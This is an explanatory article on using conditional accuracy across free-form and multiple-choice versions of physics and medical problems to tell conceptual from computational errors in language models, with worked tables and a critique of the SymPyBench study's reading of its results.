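# Conditional accuracy across answer formats: telling conceptual from computational errors in language models

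## What kinds of error are being told apart, and how is one problem put in three formats?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can solve many quantitative problems in physics, medicine and engineering. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are collections of problems with known answers, and give a model a mark for each answer that matches. The score shows how often a model fails but very little about why. A model that applies the wrong law of physics gets the same mark as one that applies the right law but misplaces a decimal point, although a developer would need to correct the two errors in different ways.

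An evaluator can learn more by giving the model the same problem in a different format. The problem can ask for a number, offer four numbers to choose from, or offer four formulas. If a model gives the wrong number but then picks the right formula, a natural inference is that it knew the physics and went wrong in the calculation. Conditional accuracy makes this inference measurable. It is the model's success rate in one format on the problems it got wrong in another. *SymPyBench* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) introduced the measure together with a benchmark of university physics problems. The paper, from Meta Reality Labs, was first released in December 2025, and the final version appeared in March 2026 in the industry track of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

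### Sorting errors by the step that fails

Someone solving a physics problem works in a rough order, choosing a principle, setting up the relation it gives for the case at hand, evaluating it, converting units where necessary and writing down the answer. Teachers were sorting pupils' mistakes by such steps long before language models existed. Ellerton and Clements (1996) describe the procedure of M. Anne Newman, an Australian language educator who held in the 1970s that anyone facing a written mathematics task must go through reading, comprehension, transformation, process skills and encoding. In ACER's guide for teachers, transformation means working out what mathematics the problem needs, and encoding means recording the result appropriately. For university physics, Docktor, Dornfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing student written problem solutions*, developed a rubric with separate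 scores for selecting principles, applying them to the specific conditions of the problem, and carrying out the mathematics.

For language models, a coarser division into three types of error is enough to start with. In a *conceptual error*, the model chooses or sets up the wrong principle or relation, so even flawless calculation would give a wrong answer. Imani and colleagues saw this in Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, which often used Newton's a = F/m in problems that clearly called for relativistic mechanics.

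In a *computational error*, the relation is right, but the arithmetic, algebra or unit conversion that follows is wrong. For example, Imani and colleagues asked the same Qwen model for the electric field at a distance of 0.00567 m from a charge of 2.09 × 10⁻⁹ C. It wrote the correct formula, E = kq/r², but arrived at 587.5 N/C. The correct value is about 584,440 N/C, nearly a thousand times larger.

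In a *formatting failure*, the model reaches the right result, but the answer is incomplete or badly written, or the grader rejects it. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case, a problem about the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity, but the automatic grader gave the model zero.

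Such cases can outnumber all others. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review questions on which the original graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. In three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and examinations, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 cases to the grader or to a defect in the question or answer key, and the other four to the model. This selection favours broken items, since a strong model will seldom fail a sound textbook problem every time. A weaker model would probably show a larger share of real mistakes. The audit also found wrong answer keys, which fall outside all three classes because the model may have made no error to classify.

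The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it is conceptual or computational. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested current models on the calculations that medical physicists do for radiotherapy, including the number of "monitor units" a machine must deliver to give the prescribed dose. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a required correction for distance in 19 of 20 problems of one type. This is a conceptual error, yet in a worked example of the same omission the result is off by only 3.0%. The four best models made hardly any errors, but three of them were computational slips that misplaced a decimal point in a beam calibration and made the answer wrong by a factor of ten. A lenient grader might even accept the conceptual error. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Scores to Steps* that MedCalc-Bench, a widely used benchmark of clinical calculations, accepts any answer within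 5%.

A solution may contain several mistakes. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the first step that goes wrong, which may be the formula, the extraction of values, the arithmetic or the final answer. Docktor and colleagues judge each later step for consistency with the earlier mistake, so that they don't penalise a student twice for one error. Under the definitions above, a solution with both a wrong formula and bad arithmetic is a conceptual error, because fixing the arithmetic would not make it correct. The definitions also merge some categories that others separate. The taxonomy in *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), for example, has one label for an inappropriate theorem or formula and another for wrongly formalised variables and equations, but both are conceptual errors here.

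Unit mistakes are the hardest to classify as conceptual or computational. Suppose a patient's creatinine, a blood measurement, is 134 μmol/L, or about 1.5 mg/dL. A model that enters 134 into a formula expecting mg/dL will get a badly wrong result. Wang and colleagues give this kind of mistake as an example of both incorrect extraction of a variable and unit conversion error. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) groups "units misinterpretation" with conceptual misunderstanding rather than with simple arithmetic mistakes, whereas Imani and colleagues count unit conversion as computation. The final number may be the same either way, so the right label depends on how the mistake came about. The error is computational if the model identified the unit but omitted the conversion or used the wrong factor, and conceptual if it misidentified the quantity being measured and so set up the wrong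 relation.

### How SymPyBench generates its versions

SymPyBench contains 15,045 undergraduate-level problem instances, about a third of them in mechanics and a quarter in electricity and magnetism. Imani and colleagues started from openly licensed problem sets and removed problems that relied on a figure, a table or another question. A language model, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, then rewrote each remaining problem in a fixed structure: the question, the reasoning, the input variables with their units, the output variables with their expected values, and any physical constants.

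The next step is to replace the numbers with named placeholders. A winch that lifts a weight of 4,200 N becomes one that lifts a weight of {F}, and the worked solution changes to match. The model also wrote three alternative wordings of the resulting template, and finally a Python function that takes the inputs and returns the answers, using a library that tracks units. Imani and colleagues ran each function on the original values and kept it only if the output matched the expected answer. About 88% of the problems passed.

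Once a function works, fresh problems are cheap. The program draws new input values, typically 20 to 50% away from the originals, and the function calculates the new answers. Each problem can then take up to three formats:

- In the *free-form* version the model sees no options and must produce a number with its unit.
- In *MC-Symbolic*, a multiple-choice version, the options are four formulas. A language model first proposes an algebraic expression for the answer. Imani and colleagues put about 20 random sets of inputs into both the expression and the Python function and check that the results agree. The language model then makes three wrong options, or distractors, by altering the correct formula slightly, for example by changing a sign, dropping a term or combining the variables differently. The order of the options is random.
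- In *MC-Numerical* the options are four numbers, which come from substituting the sampled values into the four formulas.

The check on the formula is strong for its purpose, because two different expressions of this sort will hardly ever agree on 20 random sets of inputs. But agreement shows only that the formula and the code express the same calculation, so the check would miss a misreading of the physics made before the code was written. Nusrat found a similar limit with MedPhysBench. A second program, written without sight of the first one's solving code, agreed with it on 60,000 items almost to the last digit, but both programs followed the same specification. Nusrat later read the radiation-protection report behind some of the hardest items and saw two points on which the items departed from the report or left something open.

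Each wrong numerical option is the result of evaluating a wrong formula correctly. None was chosen to match an arithmetic slip or a forgotten conversion, so a model that makes one of those errors will usually get a number that is not among the options.

Free-form questions make up 71.52% of the benchmark (roughly 10,760 items), and each of the two multiple-choice types makes up 14.24% (roughly 2,140 items). Imani and colleagues made multiple-choice versions only for problems with a single sub-question, while free-form problems have two to three sub-questions on average. The overall accuracy figures for each format therefore cover different sets of problems, and any inference about the cause of errors has to use only the problems that exist in all three formats.

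Random values can also make a problem physically impossible. One example in the paper asks for the electric field at an electron near a nucleus that "contains 1.3 protons", presumably because the program scaled the number of protons like any other input. The formula still gives about 1.7 × 10¹² N/C, and a model that substitutes the numbers without checking whether they make sense is marked correct. A model that objects, or rounds to one proton, fails the free-form version even though its physics is arguably better. In an MC-Symbolic version this would matter little, because the right formula is the same for any number of protons. Imani and colleagues report that people reviewed all problems by hand, so the reviewers evidently missed this one.

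### One problem in three versions

Imani and colleagues illustrate the process with a fan on a test rig. The fan starts from rest and reaches a given speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) after a given time. In part (a), the solver finds the fan's average angular acceleration, the rate at which its rotation speeds up. In part (b), the solver finds how long the fan takes to stop under a given braking acceleration.

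| Version | Right answer | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | (a) 5.24 rad/s²; (b) 0.300 s | None |
| MC-Numerical | (a) 5.16 rad/s²; (b) 0.327 s | 5.16 rad/s² and 0.654 s; 10.32 rad/s² and 0.327 s; 5.16 rad/s² and −0.327 s |
| MC-Symbolic | (a) α = ω/Δt; (b) t = −ω/α_brake | α = ω/Δt and t = ω/α_brake; α = 2ω/Δt and t = −ω/α_brake; α = ω/Δt and t = −ω/(2α_brake) |

Here ω is the final angular speed, Δt the time taken to reach it, α the angular acceleration and α_brake the braking acceleration, which is negative.

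In the free-form version, the final speed is 250 rpm. The printed answers imply that the fan takes 5.00 s to reach it and that the braking acceleration is about −87.3 rad/s². The model has to supply the definition of angular acceleration, which is the change in angular speed divided by the time, and convert the speed to radians per second. One revolution is 2π radians, so 250 rpm is 250 × 2π/60, or 26.2 rad/s. Dividing by 5.00 s gives 5.24 rad/s². For part (b), the speed falls to zero when ω + α_brake·t = 0, so t = −ω/α_brake = 26.2/87.3 = 0.300 s. The model must also report both results with their units.

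Each kind of error can occur in this solution. A model that writes α = 2ω/Δt, perhaps by confusing the average speed with the final speed, has made a conceptual error. One that writes α = ω/Δt but divides 26.2 by 5.00 incorrectly has made a computational error. One that works out both parts but reports only the first has made a formatting error. Forgetting to convert rpm to rad/s gives 250/5.00 = 50, which is wrong if the stated unit is rad/s² but correct if it is rpm per second, since 50 rpm per second equals 5.24 rad/s². A grader that converts units, as Nusrat's does, would accept "50 rpm per second" if the question did not prescribe a unit.

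In the MC-Numerical version, a model that solves the problem before looking for a match still needs the relation, the conversion and the division, but it no longer has to write out a number or a unit. The values come from a different draw, so the right answers are now 5.16 rad/s² and 0.327 s. Most of the wrong options follow from the altered formulas: α = 2ω/Δt gives 10.32 rad/s², and a missing minus sign gives −0.327 s. The altered formula t = −ω/(2α_brake) would halve the stopping time to 0.164 s, but the remaining wrong option in the figure doubles it to 0.654 s. Either the figure is a loose illustration or substitution was not the only source of the numbers. No option is near the 49 rad/s² that forgetting the conversion would give with these values.

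The MC-Symbolic version leaves out the unit conversion. The correct option, α = ω/Δt, has no factor of 2π/60 and is valid as long as ω is in radians per second. A model that would have divided 250 by 5.00 and reported 50 rad/s² can still choose this option, so success on this version doesn't show whether the model can handle the units. If the Python function received 250 rpm and the formula received the bare number 250, their results would differ by a factor of about 9.5. The formula could therefore pass the check against the code only if the check converted the inputs first or kept their units attached.

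The fan problem also has two parts in every version, although Imani and colleagues say that only problems with a single sub-question received multiple-choice versions. This doesn't affect the results if the figure is only an illustration, but if some two-part problems entered the matched subset, part of the difference between the formats may come from how each format handles the parts.

### What else changes with the format

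A free-form question requires the model to find the right relation, do the calculation, handle the units and write the answer properly, while an MC-Symbolic question, whose options are formulas, seems to require only the relation. A model that fails the free-form version of a problem but passes the MC-Symbolic version should therefore have gone wrong in the calculation, the units or the written answer. This inference holds only if nothing else changes between the formats, and in SymPyBench they differ in several other ways.

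The most visible change between formats is whether the model is given answer options. Options show it what a right answer looks like and let it compare, eliminate or guess. It may therefore choose correctly even if it could not have set up the relation unaided.

SymPyBench's strict score also depends on the number of parts, because it counts a free-form problem as correct only if every part is correct. A model that gets each of two parts right 80% of the time, independently, would get both right only 64% of the time. It could fail more often on the longer problem without being any worse at a single step. In many multi-part problems, later parts use earlier results, so one mistake can lead to others. Comparing only one-part problems removes this difference, which is why it matters that the fan problem has two parts.

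The third difference is grading. In the free-form version, the grader has to recognise a correct quantity in whatever form the model writes it. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) found that existing graders had trouble with answers such as 600 nm where the key had 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m. In multiple choice the grader only has to find a letter, so formatting failures are probably rarer, but they still occur. In preliminary experiments for *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, models lost marks on multiple-choice questions despite choosing the correct option, because they did not follow the required format. Small models did this most, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer.

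Even the choice of input values can affect the answer. Imani and colleagues asked a smaller, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for the average kinetic energy of a gas molecule at three temperatures, in slightly different wordings. The answer was wrong by many orders of magnitude at 182 K, about 14% too high at 202 K, and nearly four times too high at 270 K. With only one answer at each temperature, we cannot tell whether the differences came from the values, the wording or chance. Still, the results suggest that a free-form question and a multiple-choice question with different values, as in the fan figure, are not fully comparable.

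### When two versions are the same problem

Educational researchers faced the matching problem decades ago. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) put the same items in three formats, gave the resulting tests to 199 eighth-grade pupils and examined whether the tests measured the same attribute. In mathematics, it found little effect of format. This is mildly encouraging, but the finding concerns how pupils' scores relate across whole tests, while conditional accuracy depends on results on individual problems.

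The first condition for a match is that the question has a single answer without its options. Many multiple-choice questions don't meet this condition. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) excludes questions that ask which statement is false, and those with options such as "all of the above". *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) uses a similar filter, which also removes questions that ask for the best of the descriptions given. Filtering can remove a large share of the questions. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) filtered MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, for questions suitable for open answers, and 7,130 of 12,032 remained. SymPyBench avoids this difficulty because its problems begin as open questions with a calculated answer, and the options are added later.

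The versions must also describe the same situation, give the same data and ask for the same quantity, with the same number of parts. The data include conventions such as signs. In the fan problem, t = ω/α_brake is a wrong option only because the braking acceleration is negative. If one version said that the fan "slows at 87.3 rad/s²" and left the sign to the reader, the same formula would be right. Nusrat's design is a good example of how to keep versions consistent. It uses a single draw of values to produce a problem to calculate, a colleague's worked solution to check and a colleague's bare result to check. The checking prompts repeat every convention in the calculation prompt word for word. They also state the numerical tolerance, so that the model and the grader can apply the same standard.

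Two versions can satisfy all these conditions and still give different results. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult medical cases, includes six scenarios in which the patient, image and clinical question stay the same and only the response format changes. Seven models answered both versions of each scenario, giving 42 pairs. In 16 pairs the model passed only one version, the free response in ten and the multiple choice in six. So multiple choice is not always easier, although people interpreting conditional accuracy tend to treat it as the version with steps removed. Some of the 16 differences may not be due to format, since a model can give different answers to the same question in the same format.

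## How is conditional accuracy calculated, and what should it be compared with?

Conditional accuracy is P(right on B | wrong on A), where A and B are two versions of the same problems and the bar means "given". It is easy to calculate, but to judge whether the result is high or low, the evaluator needs something to compare it with.

### The two-by-two table

Every matched problem has one of four outcomes. In the table below, the first letter is the result on A and the second is the result on B, so WR is the number of problems that the model got wrong on A and right on B.

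| | Right on B | Wrong on B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on A | RR | RW |
| Wrong on A | WR | WW |

Conditional accuracy on B after failure on A is WR/(WR + WW), which uses only the bottom row. Unconditional accuracy on B is (RR + WR) divided by the sum of all four counts. Both must be calculated on the same matched problems, so SymPyBench's overall scores for each format can't be used.

Swapping A and B gives a different quantity, RW/(RW + WW), which comes from the right-hand column. The two fractions have only WW in common, so one can be high while the other is low.

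Tables like this were used before SymPyBench. In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) gave three models 100 questions about maternal and infant care, once as multiple choice and once as open questions marked by people. The models got a fairly large number of questions right only in multiple choice. Li and colleagues summarised each table by the correlation between the two sets of marks, which was 0.39 for GPT-4, and called the values remarkably low. But right-or-wrong marks can correlate perfectly only if the two accuracies are equal. With accuracies of 60% and 90%, for example, the highest possible correlation is 0.41.

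### From success on B to the cause of failure on A

Imani and colleagues reason that a model whose errors were mainly conceptual would fail every version of a problem, so they read a low conditional accuracy as a sign of missing concepts and a high one as a sign of trouble with the format. For a single problem, the argument goes like this:

1. Versions A and B need the same concept, and the model either has that concept or lacks it.
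2. A model that lacks the concept gets every version wrong.
3. This model got A wrong but B right, so it has the concept.
4. A model that has the concept gets A wrong only because of something that A demands and B does not.
5. The failure on A therefore came from that extra demand.

If B is MC-Symbolic, A also requires the calculation and the units, plus a written answer when A is the free-form version. Swapping A and B changes what conditional accuracy measures as well as its value, because failures on MC-Symbolic would then have to come from something that only MC-Symbolic requires, such as telling four similar formulas apart.

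The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each can be false. A model that lacks the concept will still be right 25% of the time if it guesses at random among four options. A model can also choose the right principle on one attempt and the wrong one on the next, so it can't be classified simply as having or lacking the concept.

An evaluator can use this argument to infer from a success on B that the model has the concept, but not to infer from a second failure that the model lacks it. The second inference would also require that a model with the concept always gets B right, but a model that knows the physics might still overlook a minus sign in one of the options.

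### Comparison with unconditional accuracy

Suppose a model attempts 200 problems in both multiple-choice versions. It fails 80 of them on MC-Numerical and gets 64 of those right on MC-Symbolic, so its conditional accuracy is 64/80, or 80%. By the argument above, most of the numerical failures were not conceptual. But how much we can conclude from the 80% depends on the 120 problems the model got right on MC-Numerical. The table shows two possibilities.

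| MC-Numerical | MC-Symbolic | Problems, if MC-Symbolic accuracy is 80% overall | Problems, if it is 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96 | 116 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 16 |

If overall accuracy on MC-Symbolic is 80%, the model gets 96 of the 120 other problems right, which is also 80%. Failing the numerical version therefore does not change the model's chance of choosing the right formula, and the conditional accuracy gives no information beyond the overall accuracy.

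If overall accuracy is 90%, the model gets 116 of the other 120 problems right, or 96.7%. It fails both versions of 16 problems, twice the 8 (10% of the 80) we would expect if the failures were unrelated. A missing concept could explain the extra overlap, but so could a wrong answer key.

So the same 80% can fit a model whose failures on the two versions are unrelated or one whose failures partly share a cause. The reverse conditional accuracy, on MC-Numerical after failure on MC-Symbolic, also differs between the two cases: it is 24/40, or 60%, in the first and 4/20, or 20%, in the second. The model's unconditional accuracy on MC-Numerical is 60% in both.

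The paired medical cases in *ClinEdge* show how conditional accuracy can mislead when it isn't compared with overall accuracy. Across the 42 pairs, models passed the multiple-choice version in 6 of the 30 cases where they had failed the free response. That conditional accuracy of 20% is close to their overall multiple-choice accuracy of 19% (8 of 42). In the other direction, they passed the free response in 10 of the 34 cases where they had failed the multiple choice (29%), and in 12 of 42 overall (also 29%). The low conditional figures reflect how hard the cases were in either format, although the 20% would suggest serious conceptual problems if read alone.

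The gap between conditional and unconditional accuracy can also understate the overlap, because the unconditional figure includes the problems the model failed on A. In the 90% example, the gap is 10 percentage points, but accuracy on B differs by nearly 17 points between problems failed and solved on A (80% against 96.7%). If a model fails almost everything on A, the gap will be close to zero however strongly the failures overlap. Accuracy on B after success on A is therefore worth reporting too.

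Memory researchers ran into a similar problem when they tested people on recognising and then recalling the same words. They plotted the chance of recognising a recalled word against the overall chance of recognising a word, and the points fell close to a curve that some psychologists regarded as a law. Riefer and Batchelder (1995), in *A multinomial modeling analysis of the recognition-failure paradigm*, rearranged the curve's equation to predict the difference in recall between recognised and unrecognised words. The equation then explained under 6% of the variance, down from about 92%. Much of the apparent regularity had come from plotting a conditional rate against an overall rate that is mathematically tied to it.

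The overall accuracies also limit how low conditional accuracy can go. In the 90% example, the model fails only 20 problems on MC-Symbolic. Even if all 20 were among the 80 it failed numerically, it would still get 60 of those 80 right, so conditional accuracy must be at least 75%. In general, conditional accuracy is at least 1 − (failures on B / failures on A). When B is much easier than A, the overall accuracies partly guarantee a high conditional accuracy.

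Cohen's kappa also allows for chance, but measures agreement over the whole table. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses it to compare the errors of image classifiers with those of people. Kappa takes the proportion of items on which both results are right or both are wrong, subtracts the proportion expected by chance, and divides by the difference that perfect agreement would give. It is zero in the 80% example. In the 90% example, the results agree on 66% of problems against an expected 58%, which gives a kappa of 0.19. This agreement is stronger than it looks, because the maximum kappa here is only 0.29. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that the possible range of kappa depends on how far apart the two accuracies are.

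### Estimating the conceptual share

Conditional accuracy is a success rate, but a developer wants to know how many of the failures were conceptual. Let k be the conceptual share, the fraction of failures on A in which the model lacks the concept. Let s be the slip rate on B, the chance that a model with the concept gets B wrong, and let g be the guess rate on B, the chance that a model without the concept gets B right.

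Among the failures on A, a fraction 1 − k has the concept and succeeds on B with probability 1 − s. The remaining fraction k lacks the concept and succeeds with probability g. Conditional accuracy, CA, is the sum of the two contributions:

CA = (1 − k)(1 − s) + kg

Solving for k gives:

k = (1 − s − CA)/(1 − s − g)

In the basic argument, s and g are both zero, so k = 1 − CA, or 20% in the example. If the model guesses blindly among four options when it lacks the concept, g is 0.25 and k rises to 0.20/0.75, or about 27%, which is roughly 21 of the 80 failures. The model would guess about 5 of those right on MC-Symbolic and get 16 wrong, which accounts for all the problems it failed twice.

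The estimate moves a long way with the two assumed rates. For a conditional accuracy of 80%, the conceptual share is:

| Guess rate g | No slips (s = 0) | s = 0.10 | s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 67% | 50% | 0% |

A higher guess rate raises k, because more of the successes on B could be lucky, while a higher slip rate lowers it, because more of the double failures could be slips. A model could reach a guess rate of 0.50 without special skill if it could rule out two of the four formulas, for instance because their units were wrong.

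If a model does better on B with the concept than without it, its conditional accuracy must lie between the guess rate g and 1 − s, where s is the slip rate. Apart from sampling error, a figure of 80% therefore rules out only guess rates above 0.80 and slip rates above 0.20. The share of failures that are conceptual could still be anywhere from none (at s = 0.20) to all (at g = 0.80).

Epidemiologists use the same algebra to estimate how common a disease is from a test that is sometimes wrong. Here, a missing concept corresponds to the disease, and a failure on B corresponds to a positive test. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling* derives the formula this way for diagnoses of schizophrenia in administrative databases. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the model has three unknowns but the data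 supply only one proportion. They add that if the estimate is below 0 or above 1, the assumed error rates must be wrong for that population.

Their example of cattle tests also shows why failing both versions of a problem doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. In a herd where just under 1% of animals have tuberculosis, if a blood test detects 90.9% of infected animals and clears 96.5% of healthy ones, an animal that tests positive has only about a 20% chance of being infected. Similarly, with g = 0.25 and s = 0.10, about 9 of the 16 double failures in the example would be conceptual and about 7 would be slips.

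The evaluator could estimate the slip rate from the problems that the model solved on A. The model presumably had the concept for most of these, so its failures on them in B should mostly be slips. In the 80% example it fails 24 of the 120, which gives s = 0.20 and k = 0. In the 90% example it fails only 4 of the 120, so s is 0.033 and, with g = 0.25, k is about 23%. The difference in unconditional accuracy therefore leads to a different diagnosis. But the calculation assumes that slips are equally likely on the problems that the model solved on A and the ones it failed, and the failed ones are probably harder.

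More data in the same two formats would not settle the matter. Educational researchers have studied this problem with the DINA model, which gives every test question its own slip and guess rates. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved that one can determine these rates from the responses only if at least three questions draw on each skill, among other conditions. They simulated 100,000 test-takers on a test that broke one of the other conditions. Guess rates of 0.20 and 0.20 for two of the questions fitted the responses exactly as well as rates of 0.32 and 0.05.

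An evaluator could treat each SymPyBench problem as a test-taker and each of the three formats as a question. The eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers give seven independent counts, enough to match the seven unknowns: the share of problems for which the model lacks the concept, plus a slip rate and a guess rate for each format. Lewis and Torgerson do the same count for three diagnostic tests, but stress that the method works only if the tests' errors are independent once the patient's true state is known. The three formats are unlikely to meet this condition, since free-form and MC-Numerical both need the calculation. If a problem's numbers are hard to work with, a model will tend to fail both, even when it has the concept.

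Treating calculation as a second skill would not solve this either, because Gu and Xu also require each skill to have at least one question that needs only that skill. MC-Symbolic might count as a question about the concept alone, but none of the three formats tests calculation alone.

### The retest baseline

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. If the evaluator gave the model the 80 failed problems again as MC-Numerical questions, it would get some of them right. The retest baseline is the success rate on this second attempt. If the baseline is 30%, a conditional accuracy of 80% on MC-Symbolic means that changing the format corrected 50 percentage points more of the failures than asking again would have. If the baseline is 75%, changing the format helped hardly more than asking again.

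A model's results can vary widely between runs. *When Elo Lies* (2026) ran language models three times on the same programming contests and gave them chess-style ratings. One model, MiniMax-M2, averaged 1,832 in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third. *When Elo Lies* attributes such differences to models solving different subsets of the problems each time.

A model's overall accuracy can stay steady across runs even if it gets different problems wrong each time. Imani and colleagues ran three models five times, and the overall accuracy of each varied by less than two percentage points. Each model could have missed the same problems in every run, or a different set of about the same size.

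A little algebra shows how wide the range is. Let p be the model's chance of solving a particular problem in format A, and let a be the average of p over all the problems, which is the model's expected accuracy. The chance of failing the problem and then solving it on a second try is (1 − p)p. Averaging this over the problems and dividing by the failure rate gives:

retest baseline = average of p(1 − p)/(1 − a)

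For a model with 60% accuracy, the baseline is zero if the model always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest, but 60% if it has a 60% chance of solving each problem. An evaluator who has run the format only once cannot tell which case applies.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the average of p(1 − p) the prediction variance. This is the part of the variation in scores that comes from different answers to the same question. The other part, data variance, comes from differences in difficulty between questions. When Wang compared pairs of models across many benchmarks, prediction variance was usually larger than data variance, so it is risky to assume that the retest baseline is negligible.

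The retest should also vary whatever else differs between versions A and B, such as the input values and the wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured how much wording alone matters. They gave models each question in seven equivalent wordings and sampled five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, two answers by Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

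In half of these disagreements, on average, the wrong answer comes first. If the model failed 40% of the questions, about 8% of its failures would become successes on a retest with the same wording (3.3/40), and about 22% with new wording (8.6/40). A researcher who used an exact repeat of the prompt as the baseline would therefore attribute some of the effect of rewording to the change of format. Setting the model to always choose the most probable next word reduces the variation, but repeated runs still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

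A single run can also put the wrong problems on the list of failures. Faghih and colleagues found that for a median of 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions, the result on the benchmark's own wording was the opposite of the result on most equivalent wordings. Some problems on the list will therefore be ones the model usually solves, and it will tend to get them right on version B or on any second attempt.

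A success on the retest doesn't show what went wrong the first time. The model may have misplaced a decimal point, or it may have picked the wrong law, which would still be a conceptual error in that solution. The success does show that the failure was not a fixed property of the model and the problem, contrary to what the basic argument assumes.

### Easy and hard problems in one table

Failures can overlap even if no concept is missing. Suppose 100 of the 200 problems are easy, and the model always gets both versions right. On each of the other 100, which are hard, the model has a 20% chance of being right on MC-Numerical and an 80% chance on MC-Symbolic, and its result on one version doesn't affect its result on the other.

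On average, the model will fail 80 of the hard problems numerically and choose the right formula for 64 of those. It will solve the other 20 numerically and choose the right formula for 16 of them. Adding the 100 easy problems gives the same counts as the 90% example: 116 right on both versions, 4 right only on MC-Numerical, 64 right only on MC-Symbolic and 16 wrong on both. Accuracy on MC-Symbolic is again 80% when the model fails the numerical version and 96.7% when it solves it, although among the hard problems it is 80% either way.

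A problem can be hard for reasons that aren't conceptual. For example, a long formula with many terms is harder to evaluate and harder to distinguish from three slightly altered copies. Differences in difficulty also distort the estimate of the slip rate. The model makes slips on 20% of the hard problems, but most of the 120 problems it solved numerically were easy, so the slip rate estimated from them is 3.3%. The conceptual share then comes out at about 23%, when the true figure is zero.

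Software engineers saw this effect when they had separate teams write programs for the same task, hoping that the programs would not fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains why they do fail together. Even if two programs fail independently on any given input, some inputs are harder than others, and both programs tend to fail on the hard ones. The chance that both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs. In a worked example, one program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If the programs failed independently overall, both would fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but the actual rate is 0.37%, more than a hundred times higher.

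For two formats the equivalent formula is:

CA = b − Cov(p, q)/(1 − a)

The model's chance of solving a particular problem in format B is q, and its unconditional accuracy on B, b, is the average of q over the problems. Cov(p, q) is the covariance, which is positive if problems that are harder than average in one format tend to be harder in the other. In the example it is 0.04, so CA is 0.90 − 0.04/0.40 = 0.80. The formula assumes that, given p and q, the two results on any one problem are independent. Under that assumption, conditional accuracy below b is a sign that the two formats share some difficulty, but a missing concept is only one possible cause.

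Repeated runs can help separate the explanations. In the example with easy and hard problems, the model fails about 20 problems on MC-Symbolic, but it has only a 20% chance of failing each hard problem, so in a second run it would fail only about 4 of those 20 again. It would fail about three quarters of them again if it lacked the concept and guessed at random among four options, and all of them if it had learned a wrong formula and always chose it.

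## What did the first study find, and do its numbers support its reading?

Imani and colleagues tested nine models on SymPyBench but calculated conditional accuracy for only three, all open models from Meta: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 405B ("405B" below). These models are now old. 405B dates from July 2024, and Meta introduced the other two in April 2025 (*The Llama 4 herd*). Epoch AI, a research group, ranks Maverick 160th of 248 models by overall capability (*Llama 4 Maverick*) and 405B 169th (*Llama 3.1-405B*) in its database.

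Current models make far fewer errors on problems at this level, which leaves less to analyse. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 92.1% on 82 undergraduate physics problems, after Ansari and colleagues had removed flawed questions from the sample and corrected the grading. The SymPyBench results are therefore mainly interesting as a trial of the method.

### The results and the authors' reading

The table gives each model's success rate on the two multiple-choice versions, first on all questions in each format and then on problems the model had failed in another format.

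| Model | MC-Symbolic, all | MC-Symbolic after MC-Numerical failure | MC-Symbolic after free-form failure | MC-Numerical, all | MC-Numerical after free-form failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 95.70% | 95.00% | 95.45% | 65.23% | 60.18% |
| Scout | 81.51% | 79.55% | 81.25% | 47.56% | 46.33% |
| 405B | 57.21% | 60.93% | 64.48% | 59.42% | 54.06% |

Imani and colleagues concluded that Maverick and Scout mostly understand the physics but make mistakes in carrying out the solution. After failing the numerical version, Maverick still chose the right formula 95% of the time and Scout about 80%, so they attributed most of those failures to arithmetic and unit conversion. They thought many of the free-form failures came from trouble producing complete, well-formatted solutions. For 405B, whose rates on MC-Symbolic were between 60% and 65%, they inferred that a significant portion of the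 errors came from inconsistent reasoning or incomplete conceptual understanding. They advised developers to improve numerical precision, unit handling and solution writing in Maverick and Scout, and to make 405B's reasoning more consistent before anything else.

The paper first lists the 60.93% for 405B with the other two figures as evidence that most numerical failures are computational, then cites it as evidence of conceptual gaps. Both can be true, since 61% is a majority and the remaining 39% is a sizeable minority. But the paper sets no threshold between "high" and "low" conditional accuracy, so the same figure can support either diagnosis.

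The authors also examined 100 randomly sampled examples by hand and found that the gap between MC-Symbolic and MC-Numerical came primarily from numerical computation and unit conversion. Reading solutions gives more direct evidence than a success rate, because a person can see which step failed. But the paper doesn't break down the 100 examples by type of error or by model, so "primarily" could mean 55 of them or 95.

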